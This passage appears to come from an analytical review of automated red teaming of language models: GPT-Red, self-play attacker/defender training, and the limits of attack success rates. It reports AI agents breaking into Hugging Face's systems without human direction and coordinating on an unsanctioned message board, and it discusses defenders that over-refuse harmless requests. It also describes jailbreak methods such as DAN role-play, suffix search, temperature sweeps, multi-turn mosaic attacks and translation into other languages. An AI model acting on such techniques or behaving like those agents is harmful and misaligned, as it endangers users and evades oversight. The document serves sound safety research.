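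Wallace and colleagues caution that the contest result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider. The contest comparison could not test this ability because it fixed the scenario and the attacker's goal in advance. Much of a human red-teamer's work is deciding what could go wrong and where to look. GPT-Red's strength is in the work that follows. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that it is very persistent about "drilling down into an attack that it has discovered".

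GPT-Red is also not good at attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation with the defender, which human attackers would have little trouble with, and it is not yet very good at using images. Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on both, and on jailbreaks. Self-RedTeam had a similar weakness against attacks spread over several turns. The case for GPT-Red therefore rests mainly on prompt injections that arrive as text in one place.

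OpenAI continues to use human testers, and sometimes asks GPT-Red to find variations of an attack that a person invented. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results look very promising. She still expects human expertise to be very important, and said it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed.

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes Anvil, a system in which Claude searches for jailbreaks in Anthropic's own models and helps improve their safeguards. According to the report, Anthropic says Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and matched them in the other.

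### How much more robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its other models more robust. It had already been training models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. Each new model was harder for GPT-Red to attack than the one before. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, and the model's results vary widely from test to test.

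| Test | Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | under 4% of attempts |
| Attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Attacks, datasets and domains held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Recorded human attacks from the contest | none valid |

The held-out tests were the hardest. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each type of task, and all of agentic coding. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that, among some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. This is a large improvement, but an attacker with several such attacks would still have a good chance of success.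 Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that noise in the tests sometimes prevents any model from getting a perfect score.

The figure of under 4% is not directly comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, although both come from the contest scenarios. The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the later figure is an average over attempts. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success, an attacker making 25 independent attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time. However, the test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles than GPT-Red did.

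The gains do not seem to come from refusing more. In its announcement of the results from Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company also tested for unnecessary refusals. If so, the model avoided the loss of usefulness that came with some defences in smaller experiments. It is less clear how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red's attacks.

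These results are hard to interpret mainly because GPT-Red supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training and then carried out many of the tests. For direct prompt injections, five of the six benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues report consist of GPT-Red's attacks. The sixth comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack one another's prompts. The held-out tests show that GPT-5.6 learned something more general than a list of examples. But when GPT-Red wrote both the training and test attacks, a good result doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker that uses different methods.

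The recorded human attacks come from different attackers, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader reported one success, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong. However, the contestants wrote these attacks for earlier models, so they could not see how GPT-5.6 responded, change their approach and try again. Wallace and colleagues see the same weakness in fixed collections of attacks.

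Wallace and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to keep improving each other, because a more robust model gives the next attacker better practice and a stronger attacker gives the next model harder attacks to learn from. GPT-Red's results make this plausible for the kinds of failure it can find. But if OpenAI builds each attacker from the same line of models as the defenders, a shared blind spot could persist across generations while the measured attack success rate keeps falling.

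OpenAI does not plan to release GPT-Red, because it wants to keep the model's attacking skills away from criminals. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the tests with GPT-Red. They could still test GPT-5.6 with their own attackers, whether people or models from another developer. The most informative test would give those attackers enough queries to adapt to GPT-5.6 and let them choose where to attack.

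## The objection that a shared model stops pressing itself

OpenAI gave GPT-Red its own weights, so its results don't show whether a single model can usefully play both attacker and defender, as in Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues argue that it can't, for two reasons. First, self-play aims for an equilibrium, but the defender can be useless at some equilibria, so reaching one guarantees little. Second, when both roles update the same weights, the attacks stop putting pressure on the defender. Only the second argument is specific to shared weights, since the first applies equally to separate models.

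### Equilibria with useless defenders

According to Self-RedTeam's theorem, the defender's replies are safe at a Nash equilibrium. La Malfa and colleagues show that the defenders at such equilibria range from one that refuses everything to what they call an oracle, which gives the best possible safe reply to every prompt. Against an oracle, the attacker's best strategy is to send only malicious prompts, where even the best reply scores zero, because any other prompt would let the defender score points by being helpful. With only malicious prompts, the oracle scores no higher than a defender that refuses everything, so training does not favor the oracle.

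*Reflections and Fragments*, a later paper, extends the always-refuse result to whole conversations. If refusing at every turn never causes harm, a defender that does so gets the best possible safety score against every attacker. The paper proposes considering only defenders that never fail and choosing the one that is most helpful in the worst case. Its authors include La Malfa and two of Self-RedTeam's creators, Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, so this part of the objection is no longer a dispute between rival groups.

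The always-refuse equilibrium is fragile, however, because it exists only if the attacker never sends a prompt on which a helpful answer would earn a positive score. La Malfa and colleagues prove that if the attacker moves a fraction δ of its probability to other prompts, a defender's average score changes by at most 2δ. But even a slightly positive score would give the defender a reason to answer, so the researchers also have to assume that the attacker never gives the defender a chance to earn one.

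In Self-RedTeam, some harmless seeds bypass the attacker and go straight to the defender, so a defender that refused everything could always do better by answering them. La Malfa and colleagues' own tests suggest that this incentive works. After Self-RedTeam training, Qwen2.5 models answered only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest. The objection is right about the theorem, but it does not describe the game that Liu and colleagues trained their models to play.

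### How shared weights could weaken the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues use *self-consistency* to mean a state in which one model's attacks and defences fit each other, so the attacks no longer push the defender to improve. They derive it from the way training changes the weights and don't define it as a measurable quantity.

Write a for the attack, d for the reply and r for the defender's reward, which is −1 for an unsafe reply and zero or more for a safe one. The attacker's reward is −r. Let p(a) be the probability that the model writes the attack, and p(d | a) the probability that it then gives the reply. Reinforcement learning moves the weights along the *gradient*, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. Adding the gradients for the two roles gives:

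E[ r × (∇ log p(d | a) − ∇ log p(a)) ]

Here E is an average over many rounds, and ∇ log p is the direction that most quickly makes an output more likely. What the update does depends on who won the round:

- If the defence holds and r is positive, the safe reply becomes more likely and the attack less likely. The model learns to avoid attacks that it can already resist.
- If the attack succeeds and r is negative, the attack becomes more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. The same weights have to strengthen an attack while removing the weakness it exploited.

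La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the two forces conflict and leave the model in a "stagnant middle ground" where it plays neither role well.

These two cases don't by themselves show that sharing is a problem. An attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail and repeat attacks that work, which is what a developer wants from it. But with a shared model, a change meant for one role can alter the other.

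To see how much, let g_D and g_A be the defender's and attacker's gradients, each taken through that role's own words. Suppose training takes a small step of size η along g_D. La Malfa and colleagues focus on the product g_A · g_D, which is positive if the gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. Including the effect of the defender's better replies gives a fuller account:

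change in the attacker's average reward ≈ −η|g_D|² + η(g_A · g_D)

The −η|g_D|² term is how much worse the attacker does because the defender has improved, which would happen with separate weights too. Sharing adds only the η(g_A · g_D) term, whose sign the algebra does not determine. If it is negative, improving the defender also makes the attacker worse at attacking, as in the objection. If it is positive, improving each role helps the other, as supporters of self-play hope.

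The derivation also treats the attacker and defender as a single policy. Self-RedTeam gives the two roles different instructions, which La Malfa and colleagues leave out of their notation. A language model can behave very differently under different instructions, so sharing weights doesn't force the roles to behave alike. Sharing weights does let the roles interfere with each other, but experiments have to measure how much.

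### Measuring the conflict

One way to answer that question is to compute the *cosine similarity* of the two roles' gradients, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An appendix to *Reflections and Fragments* reportedly gives a mean similarity of about −0.008 between the two roles' updates over 500 episodes.

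A mean similarity of −0.008 can still be statistically significant, because averaging over 500 episodes removes most of the noise. If the standard deviation between episodes were 0.05, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.002, and −0.008 would be more than three standard errors below zero. That would be good evidence that the roles oppose each other on average.

But the effect would be far too small to show that attacks stop challenging the defender. A cosine of −0.008 corresponds to an angle of about 90.5 degrees. If the two gradients are equally long, each step that improves the defender sets the attacker back only 0.8% more than it would with separate weights.

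The average could hide a larger effect. Agreement in some episodes might cancel out strong conflict in others, or a few layers of the network might account for most of the conflict. A small bias could also add up over a long training run. Without evidence for any of these, though, the measurement suggests that the objection is right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size.

### One frozen model with two adapters

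La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), keeps one base model but prevents the two roles from changing the same weights. It relies on *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix W, which has 16 million weights. LoRA freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,000. Training changes only the 128,000 numbers in the thin matrices, less than 1% of the original count. The added matrices are together called an *adapter*.

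The attacker and defender each get their own adapter, so the g_A · g_D term disappears and the attacker influences the defender only through the prompts it sends. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest adapter setting adds 250 million parameters, and a full training run took five hours on three GPUs.

La Malfa and colleagues tested ABS on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using Self-RedTeam's training prompts and judge. Each table cell lists the percentages for the original model, Self-RedTeam and ABS, in that order. In the DAN ("Do Anything Now") attacks, the attacker tells the model to play a character without restrictions. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on five tests.

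| Measure | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 94.9 / 88.5 / 72.1 | 89.7 / 72.6 / 75.6 | 84.5 / 66.1 / 70.6 |
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 24.1 / 15.6 / 8.8 | 23.4 / 15.6 / 15.6 | 11.9 / 5.6 / 9.3 |
| DAN attacks that succeeded | 67.7 / 60.3 / 32.0 | 61.3 / 42.3 / 38.3 | 64.7 / 46.7 / 44.6 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 96.0 / 93.2 / 95.2 | 91.2 / 88.8 / 88.4 | 98.4 / 96.8 / 96.8 |
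| Reasoning | 74.5 / 67.1 / 73.8 | 85.0 / 81.8 / 84.7 | 87.4 / 87.8 / 87.4 |

For the smallest model, ABS beat Self-RedTeam on all seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each method won on three measures and they tied on one. For the largest model, Self-RedTeam won on five of the seven. The advantage of separate adapters disappeared as the models grew, perhaps because a larger model has more capacity to keep the two roles apart.

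Self-RedTeam also damaged reasoning less in larger models, with the loss falling from 7.4 percentage points for the smallest to nothing for the largest. ABS left reasoning almost unchanged at every size, but that could be because it freezes the base model, which could help whether or not the roles share weights. La Malfa and colleagues themselves suggest that the smallest model suffered from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities, and this can happen even when a model trains for only one role.

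The whole comparison has the same difficulty, because Self-RedTeam updates all of a model's weights while ABS updates two small adapters. The methods therefore differ in how much of the model they change as well as in whether the roles share weights. Training both roles in a single shared adapter would separate the effects of these two differences, but La Malfa and colleagues did not include that test.

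The paper claims that ABS made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly more willing than the original to answer harmless requests, with 91.5% answered against 91.2%, but its main results give 88.4%, a little below Self-RedTeam's score. The 91.5% matches the same model's score for refusing XSTest's harmful requests, so it may be a copying error. ABS was also sometimes unstable. After one 7-billion-parameter run collapsed, the model answered only 3% of harmless XSTest requests, and HarmBench attacks succeeded 98% of the time.

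*Cross-play*, in which attackers and defenders face opponents they did not train with, tests the claim about pressure more directly. La Malfa and colleagues had the trained attackers rewrite 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Against the original Qwen models, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 9% with 7 billion, compared with 35% and 24% for the ABS attackers. When each attacker faced the other method's defender, Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, compared with 17% and 18% for ABS. These last results depend on the weakness of the defender as well as the strength of the attacker, but in the first comparison both attackers faced the same models.

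This is the best evidence for the objection, because self-consistency predicts a weaker attacker, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-5.4 also analysed the attacks, and found that the smallest Self-RedTeam attacker often gave advice on improving the prompt instead of writing an attack. The 7-billion-parameter attacker wrote coherent attacks, but they were short and easy to recognise, averaging 90 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 251 for ABS.

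The ABS attacks also used more varied wording, though their variety in meaning was about the same. Separation seems to have produced more elaborate attacks but not many new kinds. Showing that sharing weakened the attacker would also require the same model's success rate before training, because both methods may have improved that rate, one more than the other.

### Two complete models

Paulus and colleagues give a different reason not to share weights. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions will be unsafe as a defender. Self-play trains the attacker's skill into the weights the developer releases, and a user might be able to bring it out. This concern would remain even if the two roles' gradients never conflicted.

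Their method, AdvGame, therefore trains two complete models. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt in two ways, and the defender answers each rewrite twice. A judge chooses the better answer to each rewrite, then the better of the two rewrites. Training makes the preferred outputs more likely. Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving each a consistent score. To keep training stable, they generate the text with running averages of recent versions of the two models.

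*MAGIC* also uses two models, but trains them in turn. The attacker first learns from worked examples of 20 ways to disguise a request. Each model then stays fixed while the other learns, starting with the defender. As in Self-RedTeam, the defender loses points for refusing harmless requests.

Both papers, like La Malfa and colleagues, compare their method with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded.

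| Source of the results | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4 | 48.9 | – |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 (ABS) |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 (AdvGame) |
| *MAGIC* | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 (MAGIC) |

AdvGame and MAGIC were much more robust than Self-RedTeam in these tests, but separate weights explain only part of the difference. Paulus and colleagues also tried a version of AdvGame with a scoring system and training algorithm closer to Self-RedTeam's. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 22.3% of the time, about half Self-RedTeam's rate. But HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 4.7% for the full AdvGame. This version still rewarded the attacker differently from Self-RedTeam, so separate weights may not account for the whole gain. When Paulus and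 colleagues removed the running averages from the full AdvGame, the rates rose to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and 19.9% on HarmBench, both higher than Self-RedTeam's even though the models were separate.

*MAGIC* asserts that opposing goals in shared weights inevitably cause gradient conflicts. Its results are a poor test of this because the same safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplied the rewards in training and judged most of the tests. MAGIC's defender was trained to satisfy that judge, while Self-RedTeam's was trained with a different one. When GPT-4o was the judge, MAGIC still did better, but by less. PAIR attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam, and AutoDAN attacks succeeded 24.4% and 30.3% of the time.

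The objection needs to account for Self-RedTeam's gains, which the table also shows. Self-RedTeam cut the success rate by 37% to 43% in three of the four papers, and by 19% in La Malfa and colleagues' tests. Some of that reduction could come from the seeds that bypass the attacker. But Liu and colleagues found that self-play beat training on fixed prompts when neither method included other training, so the attacks must have contributed something. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* even reports that its results got worse without a shared model.

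A more plausible version of the objection is that the attacker presses less hard as training goes on. Late in Self-RedTeam's training, nearly all the defender's replies were harmless, even though existing jailbreaks still often worked. We would expect this if the attacker had stopped pressing, either because it shared weights with the defender or because it had narrowed to a few kinds of attack.

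### What separate weights would leave unsolved

Two parts of the case against sharing depend on shared weights. The two roles' updates can interfere with each other, and the released model keeps the skill it gained from training as an attacker. Training separate weights and releasing only the defender avoids both problems, but the others remain.

Attackers with their own weights also stall. When *MAGIC* matched saved versions of its attacker and defender against each other, the attacker improved early on but had more and more trouble finding stronger attacks as the defender adapted. The paper interprets this as the game approaching equilibrium, but a defender can also stop losing because the attacker no longer produces new kinds of attacks. In OpenAI's experiments with separate models, an attacker facing a single defender often narrowed its range of attacks too.

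It is also unclear how much an attacker has to keep learning. When Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame's attacker only to write in the correct format, and not to find better jailbreaks, HarmBench attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the full method. The gap was larger on WildJailbreak, at 16.6% compared with 8.5%. In *MAGIC*, freezing the attacker after its initial training lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender also answered fewer harmless XSTest requests, 81% instead of 94.5%. Weaker pressure from the attacker may therefore lead to excessive caution in the defender, as well as to weaker resistance to attack.

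Separate weights don't prevent that caution either. AdvGame's Qwen defender answered 94.4% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, fewer than Self-RedTeam's 98.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods lowered the rate from the original model's 98.8% to 69.9% and 72.8%.

*Reflections and Fragments* found the same trade-off with separate adapters on newer models. It studies mosaic attacks, which divide a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests spread over a conversation. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, training raised the attacker's success rate on held-out goals from 17% to 29% against the original defender. Training the defender lowered the original attacker's success rate from 17% to 7.7%. But the trained defender also refused 6.7% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from 1.4% before training. For Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, that refusal rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

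Training separate models does not fix the equilibrium guarantee either. Whether a defender that refuses everything can be part of an equilibrium depends on the prompts and rewards in the game, and weights do not appear in the proof. Developers have to prevent that outcome by rewarding helpful answers, whether they train one model or several.

Even when the attacker and defender are trained separately, they may start from the same model, as they do in ABS and in AdvGame's Qwen experiments. Their weights can then change independently, but the attacker begins with no knowledge that the defender lacks.

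## The objection that attack success rates do not measure real-world threat

A developer could avoid the problem of shared knowledge by using an attacker with no tie to the defender, but the test would still produce an attack success rate. The other main objection to self-testing is that this rate describes the test set-up better than it describes the real-world threat.

Real-world threat depends on how many people attack a system, how often they try, what share of their attempts succeed and how much harm each success does. A red-teaming exercise estimates only the share that succeed, and only for the kinds of attempt it includes. If 50 skilled people make 20 attempts each and 2% work, they will succeed about 20 times. A criminal who sends one attack to a million agents will succeed about 200 times, even if the attack works only 0.02% of the time.

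### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red teaming to a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Whether these figures show that the new treatment is better for future patients depends on how the trial chose its patients and on whether three-year survival is the right measure. Similarly, an attack success rate of 65% describes one set of attempts, and anyone who uses it to make a claim about safety is extending it to attempts that nobody has made yet.

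An attack success rate depends first on which requests the testers choose. In a large study of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them were answered without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. A high success rate on such a list partly means that models answer requests they are allowed to answer.

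The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts testers allow. They may count a goal as achieved if any of several hundred attempts works, or they may allow only one. The judge's errors can also differ between defenders.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must estimate its quantity well (*measurement validity*). A larger sample can't fix a comparison that fails the first condition.

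### Two rates that cannot be compared

The main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B Chat and another, GCG, on 31%. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. After 500 steps, the researchers generated one reply to the request with the final string added and judged it.

The stronger method, Generation Exploitation, changes the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as *temperature*, which makes the choice more or less random. The researchers generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge to assess.

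So 31% is an estimate of how often one reply is harmful, while 89% is roughly an estimate of how often at least one of 392 replies is. If every reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the second measure would be 98%. A 0.56% chance per reply would be enough to reach 89%. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, using the intermediate strings it produced.

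When the experiment was repeated with different settings, the success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% under nearly all of them. But the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with the temperature, because more randomness spread the chance of success over more goals. For example, if one goal in five always succeeds and the other four never do, the success rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If all five goals instead have a 20% chance on each try, the average for a single try is the same, but nearly every goal succeeds at least once in 49 tries.

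Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them worked at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% with about as many tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little. Unless a jailbreak clearly beats repetition, its success rate does not show that it adds anything.

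### No successes, and many attempts

If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 attempts the limit is 0.3%, because at that rate the chance that all of them fail, (1 − 0.003)^1000, is about 5%. This limit applies only to attempts drawn from the same attacker in the same way.

The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. If an attacker with mode collapse had ten ideas and reworded each of them 100 times, and the wording made no difference, the 1,000 attempts would count as only ten, and the upper limit would be 26%.

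Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions apply to a recent test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents meet, attacks could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of such cases.

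Even when an attack has a low success rate, the chance that it works at least once also grows with repetition. In the earlier example, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 independent attempts. But real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which can be compared with the rates we would expect from the first attempt if attempts were independent.

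| Attempts allowed | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

After 100 attempts, the measured rate is far below the prediction, probably because some attacks or scenarios have almost no chance of succeeding even with repeated tries. The formula therefore can't replace a test with many attempts, since it greatly overestimates the success rate here and would underestimate it for an attacker that learns from each failure.

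Attack success rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th.

At least three success rates exist for prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's average as 3.77% for indirect attacks, compared with 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figure of 20.0%, from a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts.

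The 20.0% and 3.77% rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers up to 15 attempts and the second is an average over single attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 20.0% would correspond to a success rate of only 1.5% per attempt. If they weren't, the average for a first attempt would be higher than 1.5%, so it isn't clear which set of attacks was stronger.

Readers have even less information for comparing developers. For models current in mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card had one score, for known attacks on connectors (links to outside services), and Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

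### From a test to a deployment

Tests also use far fewer queries than deployed models receive, typically hundreds or thousands compared with billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a test with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million queries of the same kind would produce about 100.

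Jones and colleagues address this by measuring how close each unsuccessful attack came to working. A query that usually gets a refusal may still get a harmful reply once in ten thousand tries, and they call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so researchers can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment.

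As a simplified example, suppose the best query in ten has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the best in 100 has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has halved. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the best in 1,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, the best in 10,000 will have 10%, and the best in 100,000 will have about 32%. A test with 100 queries would probably produce no harmful reply, although the deployed model would receive queries that often produce one.

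To test this, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write questions about dangerous substances, then put them to four Anthropic models, including the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mostly measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful text, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of replies. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

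This method is useful for estimating risk at scale, but its forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In these experiments, a related attacker wrote both sets, and it didn't adapt to the replies. The method can estimate what would happen if that attacker sent 100 times as many queries, but not what would happen if somebody else sent them.

### The threat-model coverage gap

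Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this kind of mismatch the *threat-model coverage gap*. He defines it as the distance between the population that a threat model is written for and the population that uses the deployed system. His argument has three steps:

1. The people who build a benchmark choose its harms, attacks and settings, and their choices reflect what they know. At present that mostly means English, American and British law, and Western institutions.
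2. A test built from that list rarely finds harms that are missing from it.
3. Automated attackers search the list more thoroughly but do not notice what is missing, because that usually takes familiarity with a place where the missing harm occurs.

Gaikwad tested part of this on Llama-3.1-8B. He machine-translated harmful requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and had a small safety classifier judge the replies. In English, none of the 75 requests produced an unsafe reply. In each of the other languages, between five and eight of the same 75 did, for a total of 35 out of 375, or 9.3%.

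The English result alone would support an upper limit of about 4% with 95% confidence. That limit may be correct for English, but the measured rate was above it in all five other languages.

The experiment is small, and no native speaker checked the classifier's decisions. Gaikwad's significance test also treats the 375 translated requests as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages. Even so, each language's excess over English, taken separately, would arise by chance only about 0.4% to 3% of the time. The direction of the result is probably right, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

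The results support the second step of the argument better than the third. Gaikwad's translator and judge were both machines, and the test took about two hours on a laptop. Automation found the failures easily once a person had thought of trying other languages. It is unclear whether an automated attacker would have tried them on its own. Gaikwad accepts that his argument would fail if an attacker restricted to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people do. His experiment also did not look for new kinds of harm, since the requests came from an existing English list.

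### Lessons from cryptography and medicine

Gaikwad's first precedent is bank security. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that criminals exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and human procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Researchers later discovered new types of attack, such as recovering a secret key by measuring how long a computation takes or how much current a device draws.

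The analogy holds where a developer treats good results inside a threat model as evidence about everything outside it, because an adversary can ignore the assumptions, as the cash-machine thieves did. The analogy is weaker as a criticism of red teaming in general, because red-teamers attack a working system, which is closer to what Anderson recommended than to a mathematical proof. Gaikwad also attributes the new attacks to people from outside the original community, but two of the papers he cites for them appeared at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, among the field's main conferences, so insiders were at least willing to consider them.

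His medical cases are about who takes part in a test. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

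These cases closely resemble the language experiment, in which a measurement that was sound for one group did not hold for another. In medicine, though, the harm is roughly proportional to the size of the omitted group, and being left out of a study does not make patients more likely to get the disease. An attacker, however, can switch to whichever language the model handles worst. If a defender is robust in 99 languages and weak in one, the average attack success rate may be very low even though every attacker who knows about the weakness gets through.

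Developers can also add failures to their tests after they happen. Gaikwad thinks this has helped, and notes that a 2023 study reported a 79% success rate for jailbreaks in other languages. But that study attacked GPT-4, and his own 9.3% figure is for a Llama model, so comparing the two raises the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. Faster repairs will also do little for people whose reports never reach the developer, and Gaikwad argues that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news.

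### What a real adversary has

Simulated attackers usually lack several things that real ones may have:

- A real adversary has its own aims. GPT-Red receives its goal from a training program, while a fraudster, a jealous former partner and an intelligence agency each want something different from the same email agent.
- It can spend more time and money. It may keep an attack ready for months until a developer releases a new feature, or buy thousands of accounts. A test ends when its budget runs out.
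- It can use other tools and accomplices, including other AI models, a hacked website, stolen passwords or a helpful employee. A prompt injection might be only one step in a longer crime.
- It may have local knowledge, such as a community's slang and political references, or what a particular company's invoices look like.
- It can choose a goal or route that nobody listed. If the agent resists instructions hidden in email, the adversary can try the calendar, the software that connects them or the person who approves the agent's actions.

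Simulated attackers can have advantages of their own, such as GPT-Red's inside information about its defenders. A success rate can therefore overstate the threat from most attackers and understate that from a few determined, well-placed ones. TechRepublic rightly cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

A threat model built around hostile inputs also leaves out failures that involve no adversary. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

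### What a fixed test can still measure

Defenders of these tests can reply that every test assumes a particular threat model, including tests with human attackers, such as the contest OpenAI reused for GPT-Red. Even a human red-teamer who can choose any target has limited time and can think of only some kinds of harm. If an incomplete threat model made a test worthless, every test would be worthless.

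Fixing the threat model also makes it possible to compare models over time. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier discusses, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. For a single attempt, the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. Because the benchmark and number of attempts were the same for both models, this is reasonable evidence that Opus 5 resists these attacks better, provided the judge is about equally accurate for each.

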